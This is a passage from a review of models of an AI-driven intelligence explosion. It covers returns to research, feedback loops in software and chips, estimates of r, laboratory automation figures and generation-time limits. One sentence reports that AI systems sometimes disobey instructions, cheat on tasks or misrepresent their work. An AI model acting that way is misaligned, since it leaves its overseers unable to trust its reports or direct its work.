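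In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a system's rate of progress as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Once a system does its own research, the effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, as Bostrom suggested it might, progress is proportional to the square of intelligence. This is the case φ = 2, which has a finite-time singularity. According to a forum version of the *Summary*, Thorstad replies that recalcitrance has been rising, since each addition to computing power has produced a smaller gain in intelligence than the last.

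How much this weakens the argument depends on the scale used to measure progress. Elo ratings in chess, as Ord explains, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, and an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially. Chalmers had conceded that his argument would fail on some rescaled measure of intelligence, perhaps a logarithmic one, and asked for a measure that agrees with people's intuitive sense of the word, but nobody has supplied one. Thorstad is therefore right that defenders have not established proportionality, but his linear trends don't refute it.

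### More speed or more intelligence

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in his 2012 commentary on Chalmers, separated an explosion of speed, in which machines do the same thinking in less time, from one of intelligence, in which they think better. To explore who would observe an explosion, he imagined a society of minds in a simulated world. If the computer doubles in speed, the minds and everything around them speed up equally, so the minds notice no change. People outside see the society accelerate until they can no longer follow it, so perhaps nobody would observe an explosion as such.

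But outsiders don't have to follow the machines' thoughts to notice the results, such as a new medicine or a new weapon. And Hutter's insiders notice nothing only because their whole world speeds up with them. Digital researchers who depended on physical equipment would see the outside world slow down. To a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as people, three months of chip manufacturing would seem to last 250 years.

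Speed alone could still have large effects. Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. Speed is also easy to measure, which makes it convenient to use in equations.

### From intelligence to efficiency

In his 2010 survey, Sandberg remarked on "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the field. A model seems to require understanding superhuman minds in general, or at least bounding their abilities and how fast these could grow.

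Later modellers mostly avoided the problem by modelling efficiency instead. They assume that AI can already do AI research as well as people and ask how much computation it needs. If a better program needs half as much computation, the same computers can run twice as many digital researchers. Solomonoff and Moravec had applied the same idea to faster chips, but in the newer models the software can improve while the chips stay the same.

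Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with research papers. One digital researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months there are thus two researchers on the same hardware. What happens next depends on how much harder research gets:

- If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out.
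- If each requires only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Infinitely many fit into 8 months.

Research gets harder in both cases. Progress speeds up if each doubling requires fewer than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

The general version applies Jones's law of human research to AI:

A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

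Here A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour, while λ still reflects duplication among researchers and β how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI does all the research, labour is the amount of computing power, C, times the efficiency with which the software uses it:

L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's law gives

A′ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

When C is constant, this becomes X′ = gX^φ, with φ = 1 + λ − β. It has a finite-time singularity if φ > 1, that is, if λ > β. In terms of the returns to research, r = λ/β, the condition is r > 1.

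Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, who together get 2^λ times as much research done. But the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research, so it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

The ratio r is also the number of times that efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, if the workforce grows at a steady rate. This holds for human researchers as well as digital ones, so, as Forethought points out, researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their jobs by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of the human effort behind them. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 at the threshold but differ elsewhere.

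With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 1.2 and the exponent φ is 1.1. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

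| Gain in efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Thousandfold | 7 years | 5 years | 3.7 years |
| Millionfold | 21 years | 10 years | 5.6 years |
| Billionfold | 49 years | 15 years | 6.5 years |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 7.5 years |

Whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1 makes little difference at first. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes seven years at r = 0.8, less than twice as long as at r = 1.2. The gap becomes large only if r stays constant while efficiency rises by many more factors of ten.

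The value of r determines whether doublings get shorter, but the size of the change also depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Without duplication (λ = 1), r = 1.2 would make each doubling 11 per cent shorter than the last, instead of 7 per cent, and all the doublings together would take only about nine times as long as the first. Forecasts that use the same r can therefore differ because one of them leaves out duplication, as Forethought's simple projections do.

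### Why more labour is not more intelligence

Ord objects that this model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of digital workers soars while each remains as able as before. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so where that helped more. That is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem Sandberg described.

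More workers can't always replace a better one. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a close game of chess over the internet against some 50,000 people who voted on each move. Forethought tries to include gains in ability by counting a gain as one doubling of software if it raises the AI's cognitive output as much as doubled efficiency would. This conversion is easy for routine programming, where two copies do twice the work, but much harder for a discovery that no number of ordinary researchers would make. Forethought considers new abilities much more important than pure gains in efficiency, so the model's estimates are least certain for the most important kind of progress.

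Even infinite efficiency might not produce a machine that surpasses people at everything. Ord notes that much recent progress comes from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. In fields without such answers, performance might level off however much computation the system has. Missing training data or the limits of the neural network design could also hold the system back. An explosion could therefore end well short of the best possible intelligence.

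The efficiency model also simplifies how AI improves AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes three mechanisms: AI systems may write better code and designs, generate better data, or divide work among specialised agents. Specialisation would counteract the duplication that λ measures, so a large group of digital researchers might have a higher λ than human researchers have had.

### The recursive reproduction number

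An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

He measures capability, x, by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. The recursive gain, a, is how strongly a rise in capability increases the productivity of later research. Research also gets harder as capability rises, at a rate σ. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the potential gain that reaches the next system after testing and integration. A small extra improvement leads to ever larger extra improvements in later systems if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1.

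Rewriting the efficiency model with x = log A shows how R relates to r:

x′ = δC^λ · e^(λx) · e^(−βx)

The factor e^(λx) represents the feedback from better software, so a = λ. The factor e^(−βx) represents the growing difficulty of research, so σ = β. If nothing is lost between one system and the next, χ is 1 and R equals λ/β, which is r. Otherwise R is smaller. With r = 1.2, losing a fifth of the gain lowers R to 0.96, which is too low for an explosion. Automated researchers might produce many good ideas and still not cause an explosion because people can't test them quickly enough.

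Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition from elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop. In the efficiency model, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises digital labour by 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in digital labour eventually raises efficiency by r per cent, so the product is r.

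Unlike r in the simple model, R can change as research proceeds. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that progress becomes ever harder near it. As σ rises without bound, R must eventually fall below 1, and the amplification stops. A new approach could raise the limit and restart the amplification. A measured r above 1 therefore shows only that the loop currently amplifies itself, not that a singularity will occur.

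In Burtsev's simulations without feedback, AI reaches a human level after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With weak feedback, where R never reaches 1, these times fall to 21 and 74 years, so superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner without an explosion. With very strong feedback, they fall to 4.5 and just under 5 years. Burtsev chose these settings to illustrate the possibilities, since nobody has measured a or χ directly.

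Fast progress is also poor evidence that R is above 1. Extra money or researchers speed up both the gains and the rise in difficulty, so they leave R unchanged in Burtsev's basic model. A laboratory can advance quickly with R below 1, and progress at one whose R has just passed 1 may look like an ordinary good year. The time an improvement takes to start helping later research limits the speed of amplification. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra improvement can double at most every 1.9 years, however much research the laboratory does.

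Laboratories also learn from one another, and this can push a whole industry over the threshold. Suppose that three laboratories each have an R of 0.6 on their own, and that each gains another 0.25 from each of its two rivals' improvements. Each laboratory's total is then 1.1, so improvements amplify as they circulate, although no laboratory could sustain this alone. In one of Burtsev's simulations, an open network of this kind went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while secretive laboratories that put in a quarter more effort took 6.1 years. Measuring each laboratory separately could therefore miss an explosion across the industry.

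## How strong the AI research loop is

In the efficiency model, progress in AI software speeds up if r, the returns to research, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Several researchers have estimated r from past progress. But r describes only one feedback loop, in which AI writes better software for chips that stay the same. AI could also help design better chips or build more of them.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

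*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and other techniques used in AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to make each chip more powerful. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories to produce more chips.

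A loop accelerates if doubling its input more than doubles its output. Each step in ability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then takes less time than the last. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates of the odds that each loop accelerates and how far it could go before reaching physical limits. They measure that distance in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

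| Loop | Odds that it accelerates alone | Odds together with the loops above it | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | About 65% | About 75% | A further millionfold |
| Chip production | About 80% | About 90% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

Recently, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software alone could produce about four more improvements of that size.

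The odds for chip technology come from the history of computer hardware, where doubling all research inputs has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Some of those inputs were laboratories and equipment, which automated researchers wouldn't supply, and chips are now closer to their physical limits. The estimate for chip production relies less on history, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives exponential growth, as in Leontief's economy. If the robots also improve their own design at all, growth becomes faster than exponential, unless scarce raw materials cancel the gain.

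These percentages are judgements, not the output of a model. If the loops' prospects were independent, there would be an 82.5 per cent chance that software or chip technology would accelerate alone, and a 96.5 per cent chance that at least one of the three would accelerate. Davidson and colleagues give lower figures for the combinations, so they must think that one mistaken assumption could stop several loops at once. They also leave out regulation and conflict, which they say lower the overall odds.

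They expect the loops to start in the order the table lists them. Software research happens entirely on computers, AI companies have all the data on their own work, and a new model takes about three months to train, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. The software loop can start first and run fastest, but it is also the least likely to accelerate.

### How weak loops add up

A loop too weak to accelerate on its own may accelerate when combined with another. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model such combinations in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) as a network of research fields, in which progress in one field can speed up progress in others. In a table M of these connections, the entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which the yearly addition to quantity i rises when quantity j rises by 1 per cent. Growth sustains its own acceleration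 if the dominant eigenvalue of M, which combines the strengths of all the loops in the network, is above 1. With a single quantity, this eigenvalue is the growth exponent φ.

The condition becomes simple for a network of two fields, software and chips. Suppose that digital researchers do all the software research and a share s of the tasks in chip research. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, growth explodes when

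r(software) + s × r(chips) > 1

If r for software is 0.8, software progress alone would fizzle out. But if r for chips is 5, automating only 5 per cent of chip research adds 0.25, and the total of 1.05 is enough for a singularity.

This helps explain the network model's most striking result, a simulation in which full automation of software research, together with 5 per cent automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes the full automation of software research, and its result also depends on the returns to research holding up all the way to infinity.

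The assumed elasticity of 1 matters most for the 5 per cent figure. With that elasticity, machines that do one task in twenty can keep raising output forever, however slowly people do the other nineteen. With an elasticity of ½, the formula Jones and Tonetti use for weak links implies that infinite productivity in 5 per cent of tasks would raise output only once, by about 5 per cent, unless machines kept taking over new tasks.

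The network also contains economic loops. Better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues apply the network model to AI companies and add up three contributions:

- the core loop, in which more efficient software makes AI more capable and more capable AI finds further efficiencies
- the loop in which extra income pays for data and for computing power to train models
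- the loop in which extra income pays for computing power to do research, both for experiments and for running digital researchers

AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the strengths of the three loops add up to more than 1, so a core loop of 0.6 would need more than 0.4 from the other two. The formula assumes that computing power and data accumulate in proportion to income, which can mean the whole economy's income or one company's revenue. The company-level loop already operates, since AI firms spend their growing revenue on chips, but it weakens once they buy enough to push up chip prices.

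### Estimating r from past progress

In a period of steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software becomes three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers grows 2.5-fold, r is log 3 divided by log 2.5, or about 1.2.

Forethought applied this method to evidence from several fields of computer science in 2025 and concluded that AI software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies an r above 1. Davidson and colleagues report that Epoch AI's estimates of r for such fields range from 0.8 to 3.5. They also cite Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which adjusts for kinds of progress that efficiency doesn't capture.

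One source of this uncertainty is how fast AI software improves, for which Cunningham and colleagues collected widely differing estimates. The table shows the r that each estimate implies under two assumptions about research effort. In the third column, effort is the number of researchers, which grew two- to threefold a year at leading companies. In the fourth, researchers count for a third of effort and chips, whose total stock grows about 3.3-fold a year, count for the rest. The weight on researchers is close to salaries' share of the cost of developing a model, which one estimate puts at about a third.

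| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | r if only researchers count | r if chips count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The range of efficiency estimates is therefore wide enough on its own to move r from well below 1 to well above it. The estimates differ partly because the highest covers more kinds of improvement than the lowest. But even the two estimates that cover all stages of development differ, at 3.5-fold and 10-fold. Outsiders have trouble narrowing the range because they don't know how much computing power companies have used to train models since 2024.

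### The case made in September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made the most prominent argument that r is high enough, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of advances into months or less. They focus on software and assume that the supply of chips stays roughly constant.

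Chan and colleagues first estimate how many digital researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to eight hours. That implies 20 million digital researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power than today's systems and that the company will use all of its computing power for research, leaving none for customers.

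They rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation:

1. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39.
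2. Each time efficiency doubles, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.
3. It takes about 8.5 doublings for the pace to increase tenfold.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at present, 8.5 doublings take about 17 months.

After about a year and a half, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now. Software would be about 370 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 14 times at the present pace. This calculation assumes full automation, a constant r and no other bottleneck. On the same assumptions, efficiency would become infinite two months later, at 19 months. Chan and colleagues don't expect this, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

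The average λ of 1.40 is surprising because this exponent is supposed to capture how much researchers duplicate one another's work, which would make it less than 1. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. The result also depends heavily on λ, as shown in the table, where λ varies while r stays at 1.39.

| λ | β | Time until the pace is tenfold | Gain in efficiency by then |
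|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1 | 0.72 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 37 months | A millionfold |

With a more usual λ of 0.6, the speed-up takes three years, which is about twice as long but still fast. However, r has to stay constant while software becomes a million times as efficient, which is much harder to believe than a constant r over a 370-fold improvement.

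The calculation is also cautious because it starts from today's pace, although a company that went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million digital ones would presumably speed up at once. If λ were 1.40, ten thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 400,000 times as fast. That is implausible, which suggests that exponents estimated from a growing human workforce can't describe such a large, sudden expansion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year.

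They also give reasons why r might be higher or lower than the estimates. The number of digital researchers depends on how much compute a trained AI system needs to run, but the estimates measure how much compute companies need to train one, and nobody knows whether research has the same returns for both. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting published authors. If progress also came from neighbouring fields whose workforce grew at a different rate, their estimate of r is wrong. r could be higher than estimated because most estimates omit improvements that companies make after the initial training. Most also treat an abler researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which may undervalue ability.

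The most serious of these problems is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only with a great deal of it. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. A researcher who credits the whole gain to software will overestimate how much software could improve on a fixed supply of chips, the situation Chan and colleagues consider.

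Data could run short too. The stock of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have reduced their dependence on this text by training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. The approach suits AI research, because a program can test whether a change makes training faster, but it suits biology less well, because the answers come from slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data might therefore leave the software loop running but limit how capable the resulting AI is in fields like biology.

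### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers find many improvements by running experiments, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its computing power for research and development in 2024 on experiments and only about 10 per cent on final training runs. Millions of digital researchers would have to share the same chips, so most of them might spend their time waiting.

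In the last column of the table of yearly gains, chips account for two-thirds of research effort. If the supply of chips is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is 1, doubling the number of researchers raises total effort by only 26 per cent, which cuts the strength of the software loop to a third. Even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency then gives a strength of only 0.7, so none of the estimates in the table would produce an explosion from software alone.

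That conclusion depends on the elasticity, which Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Like Nordhaus, they relied on price changes, in this case the changing price of computing relative to the cost of researchers.

As Chan and colleagues summarise the result, the limited data suggest that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1 per cent of the computing power of such a run. A company can then do a hundred experiments with the computing power of one training run, however good its software is. More efficient software reduces the computing power that a given experiment needs, but it also improves the largest models, and the experiments have to grow to match them. If small experiments of a fixed size are enough, each doubling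 of efficiency doubles the number that the company can run, so the number of experiments grows along with the number of researchers.

Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive.

Chan and colleagues reply that researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that more research could improve these predictions. Digital researchers might also run experiments with less compute, use methods that need fewer experiments, or find some improvements by reasoning alone. These approaches are all plausible, and researchers with limited chips would surely try them. But they work worst for improvements like the transformer, whose value hardly shows in small experiments, and past progress has depended heavily on such improvements.

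Some parts of the software may also improve much faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that needs two processes, and suppose that AI can improve only one of them. If each process initially uses half of the system's computation, reducing one process's computation to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole. They expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress accelerates and then stalls at the part that AI can't improve. The low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is also limited by the chip's capacity. If the code already uses half of that capacity, research can at most double its speed.

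### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues measure the core loop as a whole so that they don't have to estimate every bottleneck separately. They multiply three numbers: how much efficiency improves with extra research effort, how much AI capability increases with efficiency, and how much research effort increases with AI capability. If the product is above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

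They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They calculate that the product exceeds 1 if each additional point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point since the first coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own. This estimate is based on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. The loop therefore has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs.

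If each improvement leads to another 0.6 times its size, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, which adds up to 2.5 times the original improvement. Progress could still end up 2.5 times as fast with a loop of this strength as without it, as long as companies kept adding people and chips at the same rate. It would slow down if they stopped.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Reports of how much AI helps engineers may be too optimistic, in which case the loop is weaker than 60 per cent. But the gain per point has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the loop will soon sustain itself. Chan and colleagues cite the calculation and think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because one describes AI research that people still largely direct, and the other describes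 what might follow if they no longer had to.

### What laboratories measure

The main evidence on how much of AI research is already automated comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports two measures:

- The share of its approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026.
- The share of its research and development that its AI system Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work on its own under only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

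According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary published with the September paper, OpenAI reports that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

Neither of Anthropic's percentages measures how fast research is going. If Claude took over 26 per cent of the work and people spent all the time saved on the remaining 74 per cent, the company would get through about 35 per cent more work. Doubling the pace in this way would require a share of 50 per cent. Even the 35 per cent gain assumes that people would otherwise have done everything Claude leads. When AI labour is cheap, a company may start thousands of minor experiments it would never have assigned to a person, which raises the AI's share of the work without saving anyone time. The share of code is a still weaker guide, because writing code is only one part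 of research and a program's length is a poor measure of its value.

Anthropic also used its own models to decide who had led each piece of work. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere* points out that the company's observations are not independent confirmation of an approaching explosion. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a system that can design and develop its successor entirely on its own. The company distinguishes between carrying out an experiment that people have defined and deciding which research goals are worth pursuing.

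That distinction matters because choosing goals could limit the loop once AI does everything else. Chan and colleagues list other shortcomings. AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days. But one automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the conferences themselves.

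Outsiders now infer the strength of the loop from engineers' impressions because they lack the figures to calculate it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software's efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and digital researchers, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data about spending on digital researchers.

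### What researchers expect

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who see the beginnings of Good's feedback loop in current AI tools. Others looking at the same tools see a more ordinary advance, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Those languages also helped programmers write better tools for programmers, and no intelligence explosion followed. AI would differ from them if it took over a growing share of the work, including the choice of what to work on.

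Leaders of AI companies expect AI research to be fully automated soon. Lermen (2026) quotes Pachocki, who predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Clark, who in May 2026 gave a 60 per cent probability that AI research would go on without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen cautions readers to consider who is making such statements. Both men work for companies that benefit if investors believe them. But both also signed the September paper, in which they argue for closer government oversight of their own companies, and that is harder to explain as advertising.

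In a 2026 study cited by Lermen, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities. Twenty of them named automating AI research as an urgent risk. The interviewees agreed much less about what would follow, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI laboratories.

The split has at least two explanations. Laboratory researchers use systems that outsiders haven't seen and know how much of their own work they have handed over to them. Also, people who doubted that research could be automated were less likely to join companies trying to automate it. Twenty-five interviews can't separate the two effects, and an interviewee who is right about how good the tools are may still be wrong about r.

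## How long each round of improvement takes

The efficiency model treats AI progress as continuous, so even the smallest improvement in software immediately helps researchers find the next one. Ord argues that this leaves out an important obstacle, because improvement comes in rounds. Researchers have to design and build a better system before it can help design its successor. He calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

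Some feedback loops have such short rounds that a continuous equation describes them well. When a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, the time the sound takes to cross the gap. Rounds of AI improvement, by contrast, can last months or years.

### Rounds of fixed length

Suppose that each round adds an amount f(A) to an AI system's ability, A:

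A(after the round) = A + f(A)

If f(A) = A², the continuous version is A′ = A², which gives hyperbolic growth. Starting from A = 1, with time in years, ability becomes infinite after one year. If improvement instead comes in one-year rounds, ability has only reached 2 by then, and later rounds take it to 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million and 10.7 trillion. The number of digits roughly doubles every year. Growth is then doubly exponential, but ability never becomes infinite.

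If every round takes the same time, larger gains per round don't produce a singularity. If f(A) = e^A, ability grows like a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller each round. But only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite then. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. In continuous equations, only a very narrow range of growth rates is faster than exponential without leading to a singularity, whereas with a minimum round length, no faster-than-exponential growth leads to one.

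Doubling times don't distinguish shorter rounds from larger gains, because they depend on both. In the example with f(A) = A² and yearly rounds, the average doubling time is 67 days in the fourth year, 34 in the fifth and 17 in the sixth. It shrinks towards zero, yet there is no singularity, because each year contains about twice as many doublings as the last and they still take a year in total. A loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but only the length of the rounds determines whether infinitely many can fit into a finite time.

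### Rounds that get shorter

Ord then lets the length of the rounds vary. He proves that a singularity occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

If the total time for all rounds is infinite, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date. If it is finite and the gains have no limit, ability passes every level before that time is up. Solomonoff's halving series meets both conditions. A process that fails one condition can't make up for it by doing well on the other, as two of Ord's examples show. The figures below assume that ability starts at 1 and the first round takes a year.

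In one example, round n lasts 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2^A, where A is ability at the start of the round. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 8 and 2,048 over the first three rounds. After the fourth, just over two years from the start, it is a number with 620 digits. Ability never becomes infinite in a finite time, because the total length of the rounds grows without limit.

In the other, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to ability. Ability is about 3 after two years and takes 63 years to reach 100. But infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years, so ability becomes infinite by then.

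The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic growth will be within a lifetime. For most of a century, the process without a singularity would be far more explosive than the one with a singularity.

### How short AI's rounds could become

An AI agent can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long initial stage of training, takes months. New chip factories take years to build. Ord expects it to take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips.

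The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the underlying model will probably soon run out of improvements. Ord therefore thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report these times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

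His paper appeared in August 2026, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply yet. The closest is *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a mathematical study by Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) that cites him. In their main model, improvements arrive one at a time at random intervals, but each begins to help with research immediately. The model still produces a singularity whenever r is above 1. The singularity comes after 19 months on average if each improvement doubles efficiency and the exponents are those Chan and colleagues used. Separate steps therefore don't prevent a singularity if the waits between them keep shrinking.

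Li and colleagues then add a fixed delay before better software increases the research workforce, and the model no longer produces a singularity at any value of r. If the delay is three months, the workforce over the next three months depends only on software that already exists, so progress in that time is finite. The same is true of each later three-month period. At r = 1.39, growth still eventually becomes so fast that a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain in 6.4 months and a trillionfold gain in another 6.4.

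This proof covers continuous work, so it answers the objection that laboratories overlap their projects instead of waiting for each round to finish. But it holds only if every improvement is subject to the delay. Companies can deploy some improvements almost at once, such as better prompts or more efficient ways to run a trained model. If these could sustain a feedback loop by themselves, the result would not apply.

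### Retraining from scratch

The most obvious delay is the time it takes to train a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, considers the objection that each generation of AI would have to wait for a training run of about three months.

It replies that AI can speed up training too. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, one more doubling has to go into halving the training time, so the pace doubles after six. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

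The penalty from retraining is proportionally larger if progress would otherwise accelerate faster. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number needed to two. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues used, retraining would raise it from about 2.6 to 3.6, an increase of nearly 40 per cent.

These calculations assume that training runs get shorter as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which full automation arrives while training still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in this model.

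| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining therefore doubles or triples the time, but it doesn't remove the singularity, because training times in the model fall continuously with no minimum. Ord expects them to reach a minimum, and the effect depends on how long that minimum is. If training time halves once in every six doublings of efficiency, it falls from 100 days to 30 after an efficiency gain of about 1,400-fold, and to one day only after a gain of about a trillionfold. A one-day minimum would hardly matter, since by then software would be within a factor of ten of the physical limit that Davidson and colleagues estimate, but a one-month minimum would end the acceleration much earlier.

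Chan and colleagues also consider training runs the most significant of the slow processes that could hold back research. They mention another way round the delay, continuing to improve the same model after its initial training, but say it is unclear how far this could go.

### Research that cannot be done in parallel

Adding researchers can shorten a round only if they can divide the work. Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that growth models get this wrong.

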